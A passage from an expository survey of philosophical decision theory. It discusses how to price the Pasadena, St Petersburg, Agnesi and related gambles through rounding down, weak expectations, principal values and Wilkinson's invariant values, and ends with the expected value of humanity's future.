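Smith's solution does give a price. Suppose a player ignores every outcome with a probability below 1/1000, counting its payoff as 0. A first heads on toss 9 has probability 1/512 and still counts, but a first heads on toss 10 has probability 1/1024 and is ignored. The price is then the sum of the first nine terms of the series, about 0.75. With a cut-off of 1/2000, the outcome for toss 10 also counts, and its negative payoff lowers the price to about 0.65.

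At an asking price of 0.70, then, the first player should buy and the second should not, although they agree about every payoff and probability. Smith does not regard either as mistaken. He denies the principle in his paper's title, evaluative compositionality, which is the claim that the values of a gamble's outcomes and their probabilities together determine the value a rational person puts on the gamble.

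Smith argues that decision theory, as a guide to action, must allow some margin, as other practical rules do. A carpenter cutting a board two metres long succeeds if the length is within some margin, and no sensible instruction sets that margin at zero. Similarly, he thinks that for any gamble there is some probability, perhaps very small, below which a player may ignore outcomes and still be fully rational. He does not specify this probability, which may differ between people and between decisions.

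The results for Pasadena are sensible. Any cut-off that keeps at least the first toss gives a price between 0.5 and 1, so a sure 100 is better than the game and a sure loss of a million is worse. Altadena is worth at least 1.25, which is more than Pasadena even if the player uses a different cut-off for each game. As the cut-off shrinks, the Pasadena price approaches log 2, but Smith's player never has to take that limit. The method also prices games that have no finite weak expectation. With a cut-off of 1/1000, for example, St Petersburg is worth 9.

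Critics have mostly attacked the cut-off. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists four standard objections, including that the choice of threshold is arbitrary and that rounding down neglects important outcomes. It defends a narrower practice, treating a probability as 0 when the evidence is too coarse to support a definite figure. That doesn't help with Pasadena, where the rules fix every probability exactly. Smith can accept that the choice is arbitrary, since he holds that rationality permits a range of prices, but then he hasn't found a single price for the game.

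A more damaging problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that discounting cannot avoid this dependence. Meacham notes that Hájek's *Unexpected Expectations* (2014) describes a case in which Smith's view treats two gambles differently even though they have the same probabilities of the same payoffs.

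Grouping states that have the same payoff would deal with such a case, but not with a slightly altered one. Suppose a wheel has 2,000 equal slots and the cut-off is 1/1000. Gamble A pays 2,000 on any of the first four slots. Its chance of winning is 1/500, so the prize counts and the gamble is worth 4. Gamble B pays 2,001, 2,002, 2,003 and 2,004 on the same slots. Each of these prizes has a probability of only 1/2000, so all four are ignored and B is worth nothing, although it pays more than A on every winning slot. Smith's principle permits a player to ignore the prizes but does not require it, so the player could avoid the error by using a lower cut-off. But a theory that permits someone to prefer A has much the same defect that Hájek and Nover found in Fine's.

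Yoaav Isaacs, in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected* (2016), objects that anyone who follows Smith and also respects dominance will have to approve of arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. A repeated bet illustrates the danger. It wins 1 almost every time but loses 10,000 with probability 1/2000. A player who ignores probabilities below 1/1000 values the bet at nearly 1, though its expected value is about −4. Over 2,000 such bets, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%. The player could avoid this by treating the whole series as one decision, in which a loss is too probable to ignore, but then the right choice depends on where one decision ends and the next begins.

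Smith replies to Isaacs in *Infinite Decisions and Rationally Negligible Probabilities* (2016). He first questions whether his own view has the implication Isaacs attributes to it, which depends on whether infinite decisions are legitimate, and then argues that the implication would not be undesirable. Doubts about infinite decisions are a reasonable defense for a theory of practical choice. They are harder to reconcile with an attempt to price the Pasadena game, which Hájek, in a phrase Wilkinson quotes, calls "a highly idealised thought experiment about a physically impossible game". Someone who rejects infinite decisions as unreal could reject the game on similar grounds, and would then not need to price it.

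## Objections to weak expectations and attempts to extend them

Smith openly allows a player to ignore improbable outcomes. Sprenger and Heesen argue that the case for weak expectations relies on the same permission, which could justify almost any price for the game.

### Which outcomes may a player ignore?

Someone who pays 0.70 a play for the Pasadena game will, after enough plays, have lost money with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. This is a reason to refuse the price only if the player may disregard what happens in the remaining cases. Sprenger and Heesen admit that disregarding them seems harmless at first sight, since sensible people cross streets and board planes despite a small chance of being killed.

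But a player could ignore only bad results. For any given number of plays, the probability that the average falls below some sufficiently low level is less than ε. If the player counts every average below that level as 0, the losses are bounded but the expected gains are still infinite, so the averaged game becomes infinitely good, like the St Petersburg game. Ignoring only the highest averages, which can also have a probability below ε, makes it infinitely bad. Longer runs don't help, because the average of any number of Pasadena games still has infinite expected gains and losses.

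With an ordinary bet, the expected distance between the average payoff and the bet's expected value shrinks to 0 as the number of plays grows, so the improbable averages hardly matter. But in the Pasadena game, the expected distance between the average payoff and log 2 is infinite after any number of plays.

A defender of Easwaran can reply that any neglect of outcomes should treat very large gains and very large losses alike. Sprenger and Heesen answer that this begs the question, because it assumes that one way of ignoring outcomes is privileged. They find no privileged set of negligible outcomes, just as Nover and Hájek found no privileged order of addition.

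They are right that the reply needs an assumption, but it can be weaker than strict even-handedness. Suppose that, in a single play, the player counts losses up to toss 1,000 and gains up to toss 1,009. The ignored losses are then about 500 times as probable as the ignored gains, but the price is still about 0.70. As the cut-offs move outwards, the price tends to log 2 under any policy that keeps this ratio between two fixed positive numbers. Taking two gains for every loss leads to 1.04 only because the ratio then grows without limit. Ignoring only losses is even more lopsided. The axioms of expected utility don't forbid such neglect, so the objection stands against anyone who hoped to derive log 2 from them, but it has less force against someone who accepts a mild requirement of balance.

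### Agreement when utility is bounded

Sprenger and Heesen also offer a setting in which the improbable averages really are negligible. They treat the payoffs as money and give each player a value function v, which converts money into utility. The function is continuous, always increases with money, and stays between −C and C for some number C. If A_n is the average payoff of n plays, a gamble that pays A_n is worth the sum of money with the same expected utility:

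price = v⁻¹(E[v(A_n)])

They prove that this price tends to the weak expectation as n grows, for every player in a finite group. For large enough n, there is a probability of at least 1 − ε that the average is close enough to log 2 for its utility to be within a small δ of v(log 2). Otherwise the two utilities differ by at most 2C. The expected utility of the average is therefore within (1 − ε)δ + 2εC of v(log 2), and both terms can be made arbitrarily small. The proof uses the bound C in place of the earlier assumption of even-handedness.

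Players may still disagree about a single play. If v(x) = x/(1 + |x|), one play is worth about 0.29. If v(x) = x/(100 + |x|), so that utility levels off much later, it is worth about 0.68. A third player might value gains by the first function and losses by 100 times the second, and would have to be paid about 0.59 to play. By the theorem, the price each of the three puts on the average of a series approaches log 2 as the series gets longer. Sprenger and Heesen see nothing irrational in the players' disagreement over one play, which depends on how much each player cares about very large gains and losses.

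The agreement concerns a gamble that pays the average. Someone who plays n times normally receives the total, and Sprenger and Heesen note that players need not agree on a price for that. The theorem also changes the original problem, in which the payoffs were already amounts of utility and had no limit. They defend this change by arguing that bounded utility is more realistic. With unbounded utility, a rational person would trade a long and happy life for a gamble with a one-in-10^100 chance of something better and an almost certain loss of everything of value. That may be a good reason to reject the Pasadena game as a problem about utility, but it doesn't show what the game is worth to someone who accepts it as one.

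Alexander reaches a similar conclusion about single plays through a different argument, based on a modified version of the Pasadena game. Alexander argues that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth, and that nobody should use it for that purpose without further information. Such an argument has to show more than a gap between the long-run average and the likely result of one play, because ordinary expected value leaves the same gap. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of winning a million has an expected value of 1 but almost always pays nothing.

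Hájek and Nover also discussed the proposal in 2008, but according to Sprenger and Heesen they gave no final verdict on whether it works. Their call for new axioms applies here too, since a principle that tied the value of one play to the long run would add to the standard theory.

### Playing the game in two stages

Another difficulty arises if the player learns the result in stages. One example, which is not from the literature, sorts the outcomes of the Pasadena game into groups of three, each with two gains and one loss. A first draw selects a group, and a second selects an outcome within it, in proportion to the original probabilities.

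| Tosses in the group | Probability of the group | Contribution to the Pasadena sum | Expected value once the group is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2 | 7/8 | 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 = 5/6 | 0.95 |
| 5, 7, 4 | 13/128 | 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 = 13/140 | 0.91 |
| 9, 11, 6 | 37/2048 | 1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6 = 7/198 | 1.96 |
| 13, 15, 8 | 133/32768 | 1/13 + 1/15 − 1/8 = 29/1560 | 4.58 |

Every payoff has the same probability as in the original game, so the weak expectation is still log 2. But after the first draw only three outcomes remain, and nobody disputes that a gamble with three outcomes is worth its expected value. Replacing each group with that value gives a new gamble that pays 0.95 with probability 7/8, 0.91 with probability 13/128, and so on. All its payoffs are positive, so its expected value is 1.5 log 2, or about 1.04, in any order of addition. This is the sum of the original series when it is rearranged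 to have two gains for every loss.

Suppose that, before the first draw, someone offers the player 0.80 for the game. A player who goes by the weak expectation should sell. But whichever group the first draw selects, the rest of the game will be worth at least 0.91, so the player can tell in advance that the sale will look like a mistake.

The same objection applies to any finite price for the Pasadena game, not just log 2. If a price p is subtracted from every payoff, the gains and the losses still have infinite totals, so one can group each loss with enough gains to outweigh it. In a game whose first draw selects one of these groups, every group is worth more than p. Grouping each gain with enough losses instead makes every group worth less than p.

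One response is to deny that a gamble split into infinitely many groups must be worth the average of what the groups are worth. Weak expectations have this property for finitely many groups, provided that each group has one, because the truncated mean of a mixture is the weighted average of the truncated means of its parts. Weak expectations therefore satisfy Independence. Requiring the property for infinitely many groups would rule out any price for the game, which is a reason to doubt either the requirement or the price.

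Another response is to let a game's value depend on its stages. Vallentyne finds finite weak expectations compelling, whereas Lauwers finds them compelling for one-stage lotteries but not for compound ones. They take up the problem in a separate paper, *A Tree Can Make a Difference*. Lauwers's restriction would avoid the conflict, but it makes the number of stages matter in a game where that number depends partly on how the game is described. The coin version has a stage for every toss, while the dart version has only one.

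### Long-run differences and intervals

Vallentyne and Lauwers nevertheless build on weak expectations by combining them with Colyvan's relative expectations. To compare two options, they subtract the payoffs state by state, as Colyvan does, and then take the weak expectation of the difference. Suppose that the same coin tosses determine the payoffs of a St Petersburg game and a Pasadena game, and that option Q pays the sum of the two: 4, 2, 32/3, 12 and so on. Q and the St Petersburg game alone both have infinite expected value, so they can't be ranked by comparing those values. Subtracting the St Petersburg payoffs from Q's leaves the Pasadena game, which has no expected value, so they can't be ranked by Colyvan's rule either. But the Pasadena game has a weak expectation of log 2, so Q is better by that amount under the combined rule.

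The combined rule also solves the problem of games decided by separate coins. The weak expectations of the Altadena and Pasadena games differ by 1 whichever coins decide them, so the average difference approaches 1. If an option that pays 0 in every state is worth 0, comparing a game with that option yields the game's ordinary weak expectation.

For games whose truncated means do not converge, Vallentyne and Lauwers use intervals. The lower end is the highest value such that the average payoff over a long run of plays will very probably exceed any number below it. The upper end is the lowest value such that the average will very probably be less than any number above it. One option is at least as good as another if its lower end is no lower than the other's upper end, so a game with the interval [3, 4] is at least as good as one with [2, 3]. Their variant of the Pasadena game with rearranged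 signs has the interval [0, 1]. It is therefore at least as good as a sure 0 and no better than a sure 1, but the intervals do not rank it against a sure 0.5.

Some intervals are useless, such as the one for the symmetric St Petersburg game, which runs from minus infinity to infinity. Vallentyne and Lauwers tentatively hold that where the long run gives no ranking, there is none. They accept an awkward result about two players who stake their St Petersburg winnings on another toss, one doubling them on heads and the other on tails. The two gambles give the same chances of the same payoffs, but the difference between them is a symmetric game with fat tails, so on this view neither is better and they are not equally good. This verdict conflicts with Meacham's principle that only payoffs and probabilities matter.

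### Pricing games with fat tails

The test for a weak expectation requires both thin tails and convergent truncated means. Other proposals keep a version of the second condition and drop or relax the first. Jeremy Gwiazda's *Orderly Expectations* (2014) argues that the order in which a game's mechanism produces its outcomes doesn't lead to the correct value, and that the terms should be added in increasing order of the payoffs' absolute size. This gives log 2 for both the coin version of the Pasadena game and the two-stage version, although the order of the groups in the two-stage version would suggest 1.04.

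Easwaran's later proposal, in *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014), is similar but uses a game's principal value, which is the limit of its truncated means, whether or not its tails are thin. The Agnesi game has no weak expectation, but its principal value is 0 because the gains and losses within any cut-off cancel. Meacham points out that the later proposal is strictly stronger than the earlier one. For example, it gives the desired verdict on the Arroyo game from Bartha's *Making Do Without Expectations* (2016), while weak expectations do not.

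A game can lose its principal value when every payoff rises by the same amount. In the symmetric St Petersburg game, which has a principal value of 0, a gain of 1,024 and a loss of 1,024 are equally likely. Adding 1 to every payoff turns them into a gain of 1,025 and a loss of 1,023. A cut-off at 1,024 then keeps the loss but drops the gain, which lowers the truncated mean by about 1. This happens at every payoff size, so the mean keeps jumping between about 1 and about 0 as the cut-off rises, and the improved game has no principal value.

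*Principal Values and Weak Expectations* deals with this by requiring what Meacham calls stable tails. Let T(x) = x × P(|X| > x), the quantity that must tend to 0 if the tails are thin. The tails are stable if, for some ε > 0,

T(n − ε) − T(n + ε) → 0 as n → ∞

The Agnesi game passes the test because T(x) tends to 2/π, but the symmetric St Petersburg game fails it because T(x) falls from about 4 to about 2 at each payoff size.

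A further objection is that the cut-offs are centered on 0 for no good reason. If we keep Agnesi payoffs between −n and 2n instead, the truncated means tend to (log 2)/π, or about 0.22, rather than 0. The same change makes no difference to the Pasadena game, because the extra payoffs, between n and 2n, add at most 2n × P(|X| > n) to the mean, which tends to 0 when the tails are thin. The thin-tails condition, which limits how many games have weak expectations, thus also keeps those expectations from depending on this kind of arbitrary choice. Wilkinson notes that both Alexander and Easwaran have raised much the same objection to the cut-offs, and Meacham reports that Easwaran is agnostic about principal values because there is no principled argument for them.

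Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, finds that extensions of expected utility theory often give no ranking even where the right one seems obvious. Wilkinson's alternative cuts off probability, not payoffs. It uses the same ordered line of payoffs as Meacham's quantile matching, with u_X(x) as the payoff at point x. One removes a length ε from each end, calculates the area that remains, and lets ε shrink:

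invariant value of X = lim ∫ u_X(x) dx, from x = ε to x = 1 − ε, as ε → 0

If a game has a finite weak expectation, its invariant value equals that expectation, so the Pasadena game is still worth log 2. Adding 1 to every payoff of the symmetric St Petersburg game now raises its value from 0 to 1, because the points where one cuts the line stay the same.

One could still ask why the same probability should be removed from each end. Removing twice as much from the bottom of the Agnesi game as from the top gives it a value of 0.22 again. Wilkinson replies that every symmetric gamble is valued at its center only if the amounts removed are equal. This is a reason for anyone who already thinks symmetric gains and losses should cancel. It differs from Easwaran's original reason, since repeated play does not support valuing the Agnesi game at 0.

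### A gamble on the whole future

In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that such games are more than curiosities for anyone who ranks acts by the expected total value of all lives, present and future. Suppose that life spreads into isolated clusters, each of which may found new ones or die out, and that founding is at least as likely as dying out. Suppose also that the average life is as likely to be bad as good. The total value then has no expected value. Wilkinson represents it by a simpler gamble with the same relevant properties, the Aquila game, whose probability density is

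p(v) = a/(b + |v|^1.5), for positive constants a and b

In this model, the chance of a result beyond x shrinks only in proportion to 1/√x, so x times that chance grows without limit. Averaging many plays therefore makes the result more spread out. Even a small probability that the model is right gives every option fat tails, so weak expectations cannot rank any of them. They do not imply that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or that two breakfast cereals with the same effects on the future are equally good.

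The combined rule of Vallentyne and Lauwers can rank the first pair if saving the child adds the same value in every state. If the rescue also changes which future comes about, the difference in value between the two options may have tails as fat as the Aquila game's, in which case the rule fails too.

Invariant values do better, because they make the symmetric Aquila game worth 0 and adding a benefit to every outcome raises its value by that benefit. To compare lopsided versions, in which good futures are more likely than bad ones or the reverse, Wilkinson subtracts one option's payoffs from the other's at each point on the line before taking the limit. One surprising result is that if the future is more likely to be good than bad, any increase in the probability that humanity survives to reach it is better than any finite benefit to people alive now.

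This theory violates Independence, as a small example shows (again, not one from the literature). By invariant value, the Agnesi game is exactly as good as nothing. Let Z be a version of the game that pays the gains but replaces every loss with 0. One mixture is a coin toss between Z and the Agnesi game, and a second is a coin toss between Z and nothing. Independence requires the two mixtures to be equally good. But in the first mixture, both parts can produce large gains and only the Agnesi game can produce large losses, so removing equal probability from the two ends cuts off the losses at about half the size at which it cuts off the gains. The first mixture therefore comes out better than the second by (log 2)/π, or about 0.22.

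Wilkinson is willing to give up Independence, citing results from *Flummoxing expectations* that any decision theory that satisfies it violates one of several other very plausible conditions. Meacham's theory also violates Independence. Someone who accepted expected value because it follows from axioms such as Independence would be giving up a lot to rank gambles with such fat tails.
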